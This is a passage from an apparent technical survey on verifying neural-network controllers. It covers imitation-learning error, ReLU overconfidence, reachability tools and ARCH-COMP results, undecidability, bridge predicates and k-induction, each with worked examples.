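More recent theory shows that compounding can be milder than the quadratic bound suggests in some settings and much worse in others. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues in which the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the horizon, provided that the total reward of a run has a fixed limit and the learner's class of policies has a fixed size. The result also assumes that the class includes the expert's policy and that training picks the policy under which the demonstrated runs are most probable. Online methods such as DAgger can't improve on this in the worst case.

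This is consistent with the T²ε bound, which assumes a fixed error per decision, so longer runs contain more mistakes. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrated runs, so longer runs also provide more decisions to learn from.

The result depends on the expert being free of noise. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert whose action is replaced by a random one with probability η, while the learner must match the expert without the noise. The number of demonstrations needed then grows exponentially with the horizon T, roughly as (1 − η)^(−T). With η = 0.01 and T = 1,000, only about one run in 23,000 contains no replaced action. If the noise distribution is known and the learner can query the noisy expert in states the learner itself visits, a number of rounds that grows with T² is enough.

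The 2024 result requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly with high probability, which isn't feasible when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the learner's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This holds even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially fast. It applies to every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth, deterministic policy.

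The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner can't distinguish using the data. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but not the other one. Applying no control would keep either system stable, but it wouldn't match the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that matches them destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors then grow. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both had smaller errors than every learned policy.

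The theorem has several exceptions. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states and the expert stabilises the system, plain behaviour cloning has limited compounding error. Policies that aren't smooth, that use past states, or whose randomness varies with the state can also be exceptions. One example is *action chunking*, in which a robot policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several before it uses a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that error can compound as fast as 2 to the power of the horizon, and that a policy that predicts actions from past states gets the same reduction in error as chunking.

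It is less clear how much of chunking's success comes from this. In experiments on four simulated and two real-world tasks, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026) found that compounding error matters, but that chunking helps mainly because human experts act on memory while most robot policies see only the last frame or two. On a furniture-assembly task, switching to an expert without memory changed the effect of chunk length much more than using a variant of DAgger did. Among policies given a long enough history, those that replanned at every step performed best. These findings concern chunking and don't make coverage unimportant. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and similar systems, concludes that success in closed loop depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states met in use.

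### Confidence far from the data

As a safeguard, a system could switch to a backup controller whenever the network's confidence is low. For a classifier, confidence usually comes from the softmax function, which turns a score fₖ for each class into a probability, e^(fₖ) divided by the sum of e^(fᵣ) over all classes r. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 as the input moves away from the data.

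A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is affine on each. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx therefore eventually enters a region and stays there. After that, each class's score is a straight-line function of α. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and the softmax confidence in the top class tends to 1. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only delays this.

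Network A shows the effect if its output is treated as the score for "reset" and the score for "add 1" is fixed at 0. Its confidence in the correct action is 73% in all four training states. Above 9 its output is 2s − 19, so its confidence in "reset" is 99.3% at 12 and above 99.9999999% at 20, although none of its training examples were above 3. Network B outputs −1 everywhere above 4, so its confidence stays at 73%. The theorem excludes this case because it requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Hein and colleagues consider such ties hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

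They also measured how soon the effect appears in image classifiers by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two sets of colour photographs. The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, and pixel values are bounded. But when they moved the scaled images back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

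As a remedy, Hein and colleagues trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images and on the worst inputs near them. On colour photographs with ten classes, test error stayed about the same (8.44% instead of 8.87%). Average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on house-number images, but stayed at 76% on a related set of photographs with other classes. The training also did not remove the effect for scaled inputs. The required scaling factor rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for digits but remained 9.9 for the photographs with a hundred classes.

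Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could solve the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the architecture by adding an extra class to the output. It proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, and that in ReLU networks the extra class comes to dominate the original ones. The result applies to inputs very far away, and certified detection of unfamiliar inputs closer to the data needs other methods. Even a reliable warning wouldn't guarantee safety, because the backup controller is then part of the closed loop too. A warning at state 10 helps network B only if the backup resets the counter before the next step.

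## How far does computing the reachable states get?

An inductive proof can fail because of a network's outputs in states that no run visits. One alternative is to compute the reachable states and check that none is unsafe. Current tools can do this for small controllers over short periods, but they rarely prove that a system stays safe indefinitely.

### Following all runs at once

*Forward reachability* starts from the initial states and works out where every run could be after each decision. For a controller that acts at fixed intervals, each round has four steps:

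1. Enclose the current states in a set X with a simple description, such as a box. In the first round, these are the initial states.
2. Bound the network's output over X, for example by bound propagation.
3. Enclose every state that the environment's equations can produce from X with those outputs, up to and including the next decision.
4. Check that this enclosure contains no unsafe state. If it doesn't, use the states at the next decision as the new X and repeat.

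Each set is an over-approximation, so if none of them contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many rounds. If one does, the result is inconclusive, since loose bounds may have added a state the system can't reach. Tools therefore look for real violations by simulation as well. CORA, one of the tools in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, simulates random runs first. If a run breaks the specification, CORA recomputes it with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation isn't sound.

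### How the error grows

The small network used earlier to explain bound propagation, N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), returns x for inputs from 0 to 1, 0 for lower inputs and 1 for higher ones. Suppose it controls a system that starts in [0.8, 1] and whose next state is x′ = x − 0.5N(x). Each step halves the state, so the true reachable sets after the first three steps are [0.4, 0.5], [0.2, 0.25] and [0.1, 0.125].

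Plain intervals give a much worse answer. They treat x and N(x) as unrelated, so the first step subtracts [0.4, 0.5] from [0.8, 1], which gives [0.3, 0.6]. The next two sets are [0, 0.45] and [−0.225, 0.45]. The true width halves at every step, while the computed width grows by 50%. This problem is common with controllers that push a system back towards a target, because their effect depends on the correction matching the state.

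Better set representations preserve the connection between x and N(x). A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Here x is 0.9 + 0.1e for some e between −1 and 1, and N(x) is the same expression, so x − 0.5N(x) = 0.45 + 0.05e, which gives exactly [0.4, 0.5]. A *Taylor model*, which suits curved motion, is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the physics and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network, and CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the coefficients. According to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), NNV, which took part in the previous year's competition, uses star sets. These resemble zonotopes but put linear constraints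 on the coefficients.

Error also comes from the shape used to enclose the set. If a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, a square of states stays the same size. But if a tool encloses the rotated square in an upright one at each step, the side of the enclosing square grows by a factor of about 1.41 per step, and by a factor of 32 over ten steps.

The two main remedies are to split the initial set into pieces and analyse each one separately, which multiplies the work, and to encode several steps in one query, which avoids simplifying the set after each step. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, call the multi-step approach a symbolic analysis and the one-step version a concrete analysis. A symbolic query is more precise, but it contains one copy of the network for every step.

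### When no number of steps is enough

Even exact sets may not give a proof for all time. Consider a second system, x′ = 0.5x + 0.4N(x), which also starts in [0.8, 1], and suppose the states below −0.2 and above 1.2 are unsafe. For x between 0 and 1, the next state is 0.9x. Both terms rise with x, so plain intervals make no error, and the sets are:

[0.8, 1], [0.72, 0.9], [0.648, 0.81], [0.5832, 0.729], …

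After 50 steps, the state is between about 0.004 and 0.005. This proves that the system is safe for 50 steps but doesn't cover step 51.

To cover every later step, the tool has to compute a set whose states all belong to earlier sets. Then no step leads out of the union of the sets, so the union is an inductive invariant. Such a union is a *fixpoint*, because adding the successors of its states doesn't change it. In this example, the union after k steps is [0.8 × 0.9ᵏ, 1]. Its lower end falls at every step but never reaches 0, so the tool never finds a fixpoint.

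The box [0, 1] proves with one check that the system is safe forever. It contains the initial states and no unsafe ones, and one step maps it to [0, 0.9], which lies inside it, so it is inductive. The box works because it is less precise than the computed sets. It includes the state 0, which no run reaches.

*Widening* can find such a box automatically. When a bound keeps moving, the tool replaces it with a looser value and checks whether the result is a fixpoint. The crudest version drops the bound, leaving x ≤ 1. This is inductive and proves that the state never exceeds 1.2, but it doesn't exclude the unsafe states below −0.2. A more careful version moves the bound to the next value on a preset list. If that value is 0, the proof succeeds. If it is 0.5, the tool has to widen again, because [0.5, 1] maps to [0.45, 0.9]. Any lower bound from −0.2 to 0 works, but the tool has to widen again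 from any bound above 0.

But widening can bring unreachable states back into the proof. With a lower bound of −0.1, the proof works for N, which returns 0 for negative inputs. The proof would fail for a network that agreed with N from 0 to 1 but returned −1 at −0.1, because the system would then go from −0.1 to −0.45.

### What the tools proved in 2026

Most tools for neural controllers don't attempt a proof for all time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) notes that these tools' guarantees usually cover a bounded period, and that their performance degrades rapidly as the system gets more complex or the period gets longer. *Closing the Loop* also defines the problem over a fixed number of steps.

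ARCH-COMP is the yearly competition for such tools. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in its neural-network category, which had 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark has a time limit, and the longest is 40 seconds of simulated time. The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers, 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs. All the tools ran on the same 64-core server. The table gives selected results for three of them, with the number of decisions the controller makes within the time limit. "Violated" means the tool found a run that breaks the specification.

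| Benchmark | Time limit | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 50 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Airplane | 2 s | 20 | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 1 s | 20 | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
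| Navigation, standard training | 6 s | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, set-based training | 6 s | 30 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | 500 | proved for a smaller initial set, 227 s | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

All four tools proved that the cruise controller described at the start keeps its distance for 5 seconds. The quadrotor was much harder. It has 12 state variables, and CROWN-Reach had to split the initial states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the specification only when each starting range was a hundredth of its original width.

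No tool solved cart-pole or docking as posed. In cart-pole, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that so many decisions make the bounds too loose. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its size. In docking, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew out of control. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

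The navigation benchmark shows that training affects how hard a controller is to verify. It has two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took about 180 times as long on the ordinary network, probably because set-based training favours networks whose outputs vary little over a small region, which keeps the bounds tight.

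Results for immrax need more careful interpretation because it models a controller that reacts continuously, whereas the other tools model one that holds each command until the next decision. It found a violation on a single pendulum that the other three tools proved correct, and both results can be right. On a rigid-body orientation benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues report immrax's result as a violation in a table but as verified in the text.

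The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the four tools' results hardly changed, although JuliaReach got faster. Its proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40.

### Proofs without a time limit

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses forward reachability to prove safety for all time. After each step, the method checks whether the newest set lies inside the union of the earlier ones and whether all the sets avoid the unsafe states. If both are true, it has found an inductive invariant. If a set touches an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive. In the worst case, the method runs forever.

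It succeeds more often than a plain reachability tool because it uses *template polyhedra*. A template is a list of directions, and the method bounds the states only in those directions. A box is a template polyhedron with an upper and a lower bound on every variable, but a template can also leave a variable unbounded. In the system x′ = 0.5x + 0.4N(x), a template with only an upper bound gives x ≤ 0.9 after one step and x ≤ 0.81 after two. The second set lies inside the first, so the method stops with a proof that the state never exceeds 1.2.

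Cruise control shows why the directions matter. In Bacci and colleagues' version, the lead car drives at a constant speed, the network either accelerates or brakes the car behind, and the unsafe states are collisions. They compared three templates:

- Boxes bound each car's position separately and lose track of the gap between them. The computed set soon includes a collision.
- Octagons also bound sums and differences of pairs of variables, so they keep track of the gap. But they bound the cars' positions too, and these increase forever, so every new set contains new states.
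- A hand-made template bounds the gap, the relative speed, the lead car's speed and the following car's acceleration, but not the positions. The sets then stop changing, and the method finds an invariant.

The method computes each bound by solving an optimisation problem. For every action the network can choose and every polyhedron in the current set, it finds the largest value the next state can take in the given direction. The problem encodes the network exactly, using integer variables to record whether each ReLU is active. It represents nonlinear physics with interval bounds on a grid of small cells.

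Bacci and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers, of 32 units each for a bouncing ball and 64 for the other tasks, with a limit of 300 seconds. The times are averages over the successful proofs:

| Task | Template | Proved safe | Steps until the sets stopped changing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
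| Cruise control | hand-made | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with sensor noise | hand-made | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | hand-made | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | hand-made | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

Boxes and octagons proved nothing on cruise control or cart-pole. For comparison, Bacci and colleagues analysed the network alone to find the range of observations in which it could choose each action, then used those ranges in place of the network. This method failed on every controller.

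They conclude that only a few of the cruise controllers remain safe with sensor noise. This doesn't quite follow from the results, because a failed proof may mean only that the template was too coarse or that time ran out. Also, with the cruise control set-up as printed, no controller could avoid a collision from the closest start. The cars start as little as 30 metres apart with a closing speed of 8 metres per second, and the strongest braking is 1 metre per second squared, so matching the lead car's speed takes 32 metres. The experiments presumably used slightly different values.

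The cart-pole proofs also use a different specification from the competition's. They show that the pole never falls past a given angle, however long the system runs, but they don't limit how far the cart can roll. The competition's specification is much stricter, requiring the pole and the cart to settle within 0.001 of their targets between 8 and 10 seconds.

Someone who understands the system still has to choose the template. Manna and Pnueli described the same creative step, but it is smaller here because the user chooses only the directions and the method computes the bounds. One template also worked for many networks trained on the same task.

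### Working backwards

*Backward reachability* starts from the unsafe states and computes the states that can lead to them. If none of these is an initial state, the system is safe. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that a forward set is mainly useful for a particular set of initial states, whereas a backward set identifies the states from which the system is safe in general.

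For x′ = 0.5x + 0.4N(x), searching backwards works much better than searching forwards. The next state exceeds 1.2 only if the current one exceeds 1.6, and it falls below −0.2 only if the current one is below −0.4. All of these states are already unsafe, so the backward search finds nothing new and stops after one step. The safety property, −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1.2, is therefore itself inductive. In most systems, however, the backward set grows at first. For a cruise controller, it includes states in which the gap is still acceptable but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

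Because disturbances can change which states a system reaches, Akinwande and colleagues define two backward sets, the states that *may* reach a target under some disturbance and the states that *must* reach it under every disturbance. Proving that the system avoids unsafe states requires an over-approximation of the may set, while proving that it reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the must set, so that every state included is certain to reach the goal.

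Working backwards through a network is difficult because many inputs can give the same output. For example, N(x) is 1 for every x from 1 upwards, so an output of 1 leaves the input almost unrestricted. The method of Akinwande and colleagues starts with the whole region in which the system is meant to operate and finds a box around the states that may reach the target. It then repeats the calculation inside that box, where its approximations are tighter, until the box stops shrinking noticeably. On the rigid-body benchmark, five steps gave a set with less than 1/2,900 of the volume of the set produced by an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP.

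Their FaBRIC strategy works forwards from the initial states for most of the time limit and backwards from the target for the last few steps. The system avoids the unsafe states if none of the forward sets contains one and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets. They tested it with controllers half the size of the competition's, the same size and twice the size. For the largest controller of a simple car model, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. FaBRIC took 385 seconds for the first proof and 409 for the second. On the rigid-body benchmark, FaBRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis to prove both, and on an easier benchmark it was slower on each proof. All these results still apply only up to a fixed time limit.

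A related calculation has no time limit and looks for the states from which *some* choice of control could keep the system within its constraints forever. The set of all such states is called the maximal controlled invariant set. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates it from inside and outside for systems in which a network corrects the model of the physics. This can show that a safe controller exists, but it doesn't verify any particular controller.

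### Why no tool can settle every case

Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that the general problem is undecidable, so more computing power can't fully remove the difficulty. The input is a ReLU network with rational weights, an environment, and sets of initial and target states, both defined by linear inequalities. The question is whether any run from an initial state ever reaches a target state.

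Whether the system can reach a target state remains undecidable even if the network has whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and there is a single initial state. The target can be as simple as one output equalling a given number, and the environment can just pass the network's output back as its next input. A second version of the result needs only one hidden layer, but doesn't fix the number of inputs and outputs.

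The proof builds a network that executes a computer program one instruction at a time. The program has two whole-number counters and can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter above zero, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. Such programs can carry out any computation, so by the halting problem no algorithm can decide in general whether one will stop. The network's three inputs are the current line number p and the two counters. For whole numbers, the expression ReLU(ReLU(p − n + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − n)) is 1 if the program is at line n and 0 otherwise. Adding this value to a counter therefore carries out an "add 1" instruction only when the program is at line n. Similar expressions handle the other instructions. The network then reaches the line number of the stop instruction exactly when the program stops.

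Schilling and Zimmermann show that if the environment is linear, or switches between several linear rules, an algorithm can check whether a target is reachable in no steps, in one step, in two, and so on. This search eventually finds the violation if the system is unsafe, but it may never end if the system is safe, and no algorithm can confirm safety in every safe case. With a fixed limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes decidable for these environments because the algorithm can check every step.

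Like the undecidability of finding invariants, this result is about the worst case. A tool can still prove many particular systems safe, as Bacci and colleagues did. It can also check an invariant that someone proposes. If the environment is linear and the proposed invariant is made of linear inequalities, that check involves a single step and is decidable.

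## How is a candidate invariant checked against a network?

A candidate invariant for a loop that contains a network must contain the initial states and exclude the unsafe ones. These two conditions are usually easy to check because they don't involve the network. It is hard to check that the candidate is inductive, meaning that every step from a state in the candidate leads to a state that is also in it.

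### One formula, two kinds of solver

For a system controlled by a network, the induction check has this form:

Inv ∧ Net ∧ Env ⇒ Inv′

Here Net means that the network outputs the command a in state s, and Env describes which states can follow when the environment receives a in state s.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, such as Z3, accept formulas like this and search for values that satisfy them, so they can look for a counterexample to induction. But every ReLU adds a case distinction, and a general-purpose solver soon has too many cases to check. Network verifiers handle ReLUs much better, but they normally accept only a condition on the inputs and a separate condition on the outputs.

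Zhou and Tripakis tried two ways to give a network verifier the whole formula. The first was to write the environment into the two conditions, which failed because an equation like x′ = x + 0.1a uses the network's input and output together. The second was to build the environment into the network as extra operations, but the verifiers of the time didn't support the ones required, such as adding the network's input to its output. A noisy environment is also a problem because it allows many next states, while a network gives only one output for each input.

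This restriction has eased since then. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, puts the equations of motion inside the graph that α,β-CROWN analyses and lets the user constrain both the inputs and the resulting next state. A noise term could be added to the graph as another bounded input. The tutorial's example uses this method to choose a safe command for a single step. That is a different task from checking an invariant, but the method removes the same obstacle.

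### The bridge predicate

The solution of Zhou and Tripakis is to break the formula into two, using a new property that they call a *bridge predicate*:

1. Inv ∧ Net ⇒ Bridge
2. Bridge ∧ Env ⇒ Inv′

Condition 1 suits a network verifier because it involves the network but not the environment. An SMT solver suits condition 2, which involves only the environment. If both conditions hold, the original formula also holds.

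The simplest bridge describes only the network's possible outputs, but this can lose too much information. For the counter whose network outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, which makes the counter add 1, and outputs 1 at 3, which makes it reset, the candidate 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is inductive. The tightest bridge about outputs alone is "a is −1 or 1". This allows s = 3 with a = −1, which takes the counter to 4, so condition 2 fails. The network never outputs −1 at 3, but the bridge doesn't specify which output belongs to which state.

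A bridge that mentions inputs as well as outputs solves this. In this example, the bridge can be "s is 0, 1 or 2 and a = −1, or s = 3 and a = 1", and all of these combinations lead to a state between 0 and 3. If a candidate is inductive, a bridge of this kind always exists, because Inv ∧ Net is itself such a bridge. However, choosing it turns condition 2 back into the original formula. A useful bridge has to be simpler than the network and still precise enough to satisfy condition 2.

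### Splitting, bounding and checking

Zhou and Tripakis build the bridge automatically by dividing the candidate into pieces:

1. Start with one piece, the whole candidate.
2. Take a piece and use the network verifier to bound the network's outputs on it.
3. Ask the SMT solver whether every state in the piece, combined with every output within the bounds, leads back into the candidate. If so, add the piece and its bounds to the bridge.
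4. If not, ask whether all of these combinations lead out of the candidate. If so, stop, because the candidate is not inductive.
5. If some lead back and some lead out, split the piece and return to step 2 with the parts.

The candidate is inductive if the algorithm has no pieces left to check. Condition 1 needs no separate check because the pieces cover the candidate and the output bounds are sound.

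For example, the algorithm can check the candidate −0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1 for the system x′ = x − 0.5N(x) from the discussion of reachable states. The network N returns x for inputs between 0 and 1, and 0 for lower inputs. Over the whole box, the output lies between 0 and 1, so combining every state in the box with every output in that range gives next states from −0.6 to 1. Some of these are outside the box, so the algorithm splits it at the midpoint, 0.45. On the upper half, the output is between 0.45 and 1 and the next state is between −0.05 and 0.775, so this piece passes. The lower half fails and needs more splitting. After a total of four splits, all five pieces pass.

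The candidate 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is also inductive, since every step from it halves the state, but the algorithm never finishes on it. However many times it splits the candidate, one piece is [0, w], on which the output also ranges over [0, w]. Combining the state 0 with the output w gives a next state of −0.5w, which is outside the candidate. Tighter bounds on the output wouldn't help, because [0, w] is already its exact range. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that the algorithm may split forever when there are infinitely many states, although it stopped in all their experiments.

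When step 4 refutes a candidate, the refutation is correct because the bounds contain the network's real outputs, so every state in that piece is a counterexample to induction. For the counter with network B, the algorithm can refute the candidate 0 ≤ s ≤ 10 once it isolates the state 10. In a noisy environment, step 4 is stricter than necessary because it requires every possible next state to be outside the candidate, although one would be enough to break induction.

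### The maze experiment

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on a point moving in a plane, which they call a 2D maze. The state is the position (x, y). The network outputs two numbers, a and b, and each step adds 0.1a to x and 0.1b to y. The point starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7, and the network should move it to where both coordinates are between 0.8 and 0.9. The safety property is that x stays between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98.

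They supplied the candidate by hand, as the box 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95, and used it for every network. The networks came in nine sizes, from two layers of 32 units (2×32) to two layers of 1,024. They trained a new set of networks for a second version of the maze, in which noise multiplies each move by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. Z3 checked the environment's part, and AutoLIRPA, the bound-propagation library inside α,β-CROWN, bounded the networks. For comparison, they also gave Z3 the whole formula, with a one-hour limit. The table shows some of the results.

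| Network | Whole formula, no noise | Whole formula, noise | With bridge, no noise | With bridge, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 52 s | 40 s | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| 2×48 | 410 s | 3,002 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| 2×56 | 1,204 s | over 1 hour | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 2×128 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 2.2 s (refuted) | 1.4 s |
| 2×512 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.0 s | 2.3 s |
| 2×1024 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 1.9 s | 5.2 s |

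With the bridge, the check proved the candidate inductive in 17 of the 18 cases and refuted it in the other. The time depends mainly on how many times the algorithm has to split a piece, which isn't a simple function of network size. Without noise, the 2×56 network needed 8 splits, the 2×512 network 60 and the 2×1024 network 38.

Each split halves a piece along every dimension, which gives four parts in the two-dimensional maze. The hardest proof, for the 2×1024 network with noise, took 102 splits and produced a bridge with 307 pieces. In a system with 12 state variables, like the quadrotor in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, each split would give 4,096 parts, so the times in the table are of little use for predicting times on such systems.

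An invariant is also easy to guess for the maze. The candidate is the safe region with a thin strip removed along each edge. This works because the point has no momentum, so a good command at the edge of the box immediately moves it back inside. A cruise controller needs a candidate that relates the gap to the speed, which the implementation could only approximate because it accepts only unions of boxes. Zhou and Tripakis leave finding candidates automatically to future work.

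The candidate is refuted for the 2×128 network in the maze without noise, because from some part of the box this network moves the point out of the box. Like any counterexample to induction, this doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Zhou and Tripakis also ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the noise-free maze, and both proved the 2×128 network safe for 50 steps. A different candidate might prove it safe for any number of steps.

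The reachability tools also failed on some networks. NNV couldn't prove that the 2×40 and 2×512 networks were safe for 50 steps, and JuliaReach couldn't do so for 2×512 and 2×1024. In each case the computed set extended beyond the safe region. The candidate box is inductive for all three networks, so they are safe for any number of steps, and the failures came from over-approximation. Every reachability run finished within a few seconds, so neither approach was much faster. The appendix reporting this comparison concludes that the inductive method verified safety in every scenario, which overlooks the 2×128 network.

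### k-induction on learned policies

k-induction, which assumes the property in several consecutive states, doesn't need a hand-made candidate. Amir and colleagues apply it to reinforcement-learning controllers with a tool called whiRL 2.0, which uses Marabou to answer the queries about the network. For each k, starting from a small value, the tool searches for a violation within k steps of an initial state, which would refute the property, and then tries the induction step, which would prove it. If neither settles the question, the tool raises k by 1 and tries again until it runs out of time. Its predecessor, whiRL 1.0, had only the first search, so it could find violations but could seldom prove that there were none.

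The first test case was Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. It has 48 hidden units and 30 inputs, which are three statistics for each of its last 10 decisions: how quickly delays are growing, how long they are compared with the shortest delay so far, and how fast the computer sends data compared with how fast the data arrives. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. Each step replaces the oldest set of statistics with a new one, so consecutive input vectors share nine of their ten sets. The tool requires the shared sets to match, which reduces the number of sequences it has to consider.

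Aurora should recover from any situation, so Amir and colleagues treat every state as an initial state. Every state then counts as reachable, which removes the usual problem of unreachable counterexamples.

They proved two liveness properties. The first is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent. To prove this, the tool looks for k consecutive decisions under excellent conditions, none of which raises the rate. No such sequence exists for k = 2, so Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two decisions while conditions stay excellent. The proof took a few seconds.

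The second property is that Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate if conditions stay poor, meaning that it sends data at least twice as fast as the data arrives. Checking this needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours, even though five copies of the network have only 240 hidden units in total. The two properties differ in other ways, so k may not be the only reason for the longer time, but Amir and colleagues warn that duplicating the network can make the run time grow exponentially.

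The second case, Pensieve, chooses the resolution of each piece of a streamed video. whiRL 1.0 had already shown that Pensieve doesn't always raise the resolution when downloads are fast, but whether it lowers the resolution when they are slow was still open. whiRL 2.0 proved in about 20 minutes, with k = 1, that the highest resolution is never the most probable choice when downloads are slow, which is how the appendix formulates the property. The proof covers only the case where every piece lasts 4 seconds and recent pieces all took the same time to download, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1.

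k-induction played no part in the third case, DeepRM, which assigns waiting jobs to a computer cluster. whiRL 1.0 had shown that it doesn't prefer to wait when the cluster is idle and the queue is full of small jobs, and had found states in which it fails to wait when the cluster is full. Amir and colleagues then used *abstraction*, which lets chosen inputs take any value, so that a proof covers all of them. They let the cluster's load vary freely and proved within seconds that when all the queued jobs are identical, DeepRM always gives a higher probability to starting the second job than to waiting. This explains both earlier results. The network never prefers to wait in these situations, whether or not there is room for a job, so the failures on a full cluster were the rule.

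### Simple invariants found by binary search

whiRL 2.0 can also search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants, which in practice are bounds on the network's inputs or outputs. For example, Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions, which it shouldn't do. To find out by how much, the tool fixes the range of inputs that count as excellent and asks the verifier whether the output can be as low as some value. It then repeats the question, halving the interval of possible answers each time, until it knows the largest possible decrease to the required precision. This takes a few seconds.

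These bounds describe the network alone. They rule out unsafe behaviour in the closed loop only because the model treats every state as reachable.

In a second search, Amir and colleagues looked for the conditions under which Aurora wrongly fails to slow down. They retrained Aurora several times on the same data until each version earned a similar reward, then compared the versions. Some failed only when the highest recent ratio of sending to arrival was at least twice the lowest. In others, failure depended on the absolute size of the ratios. Versions with nearly equal rewards had therefore learned different rules for unfamiliar inputs, as with networks A and B.

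Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, build a similar search into training. Their tool looks for the strictest version of a property that the current network satisfies. When a check fails, the tool uses the counterexample to choose the next value to try, which can save steps. If a network's output should never fall below 0 but the tool can prove only that it stays above −5, the training procedure adjusts the rewards according to that gap and continues until the verifier proves the bound of 0.

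### Networks with memory

A recurrent network keeps a memory between inputs, so it is a transition system even without an environment. One way to verify it is to unroll it, copying the network once for every time step. Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by replacing the memory with an ordinary input that can take any value the invariant allows. One query then checks that the invariant still holds after one step, and another checks that it implies the property.

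In the earlier running-total example, where no input adds more than 3, the invariant proves that the output can't reach 16 within five steps. If the invariant fails its own check, the search loosens the bound. If it holds but doesn't imply the property, the search tightens the bound. With several memory units, changing one bound can invalidate another, so Jacoby and colleagues use an optimiser to find a consistent set.

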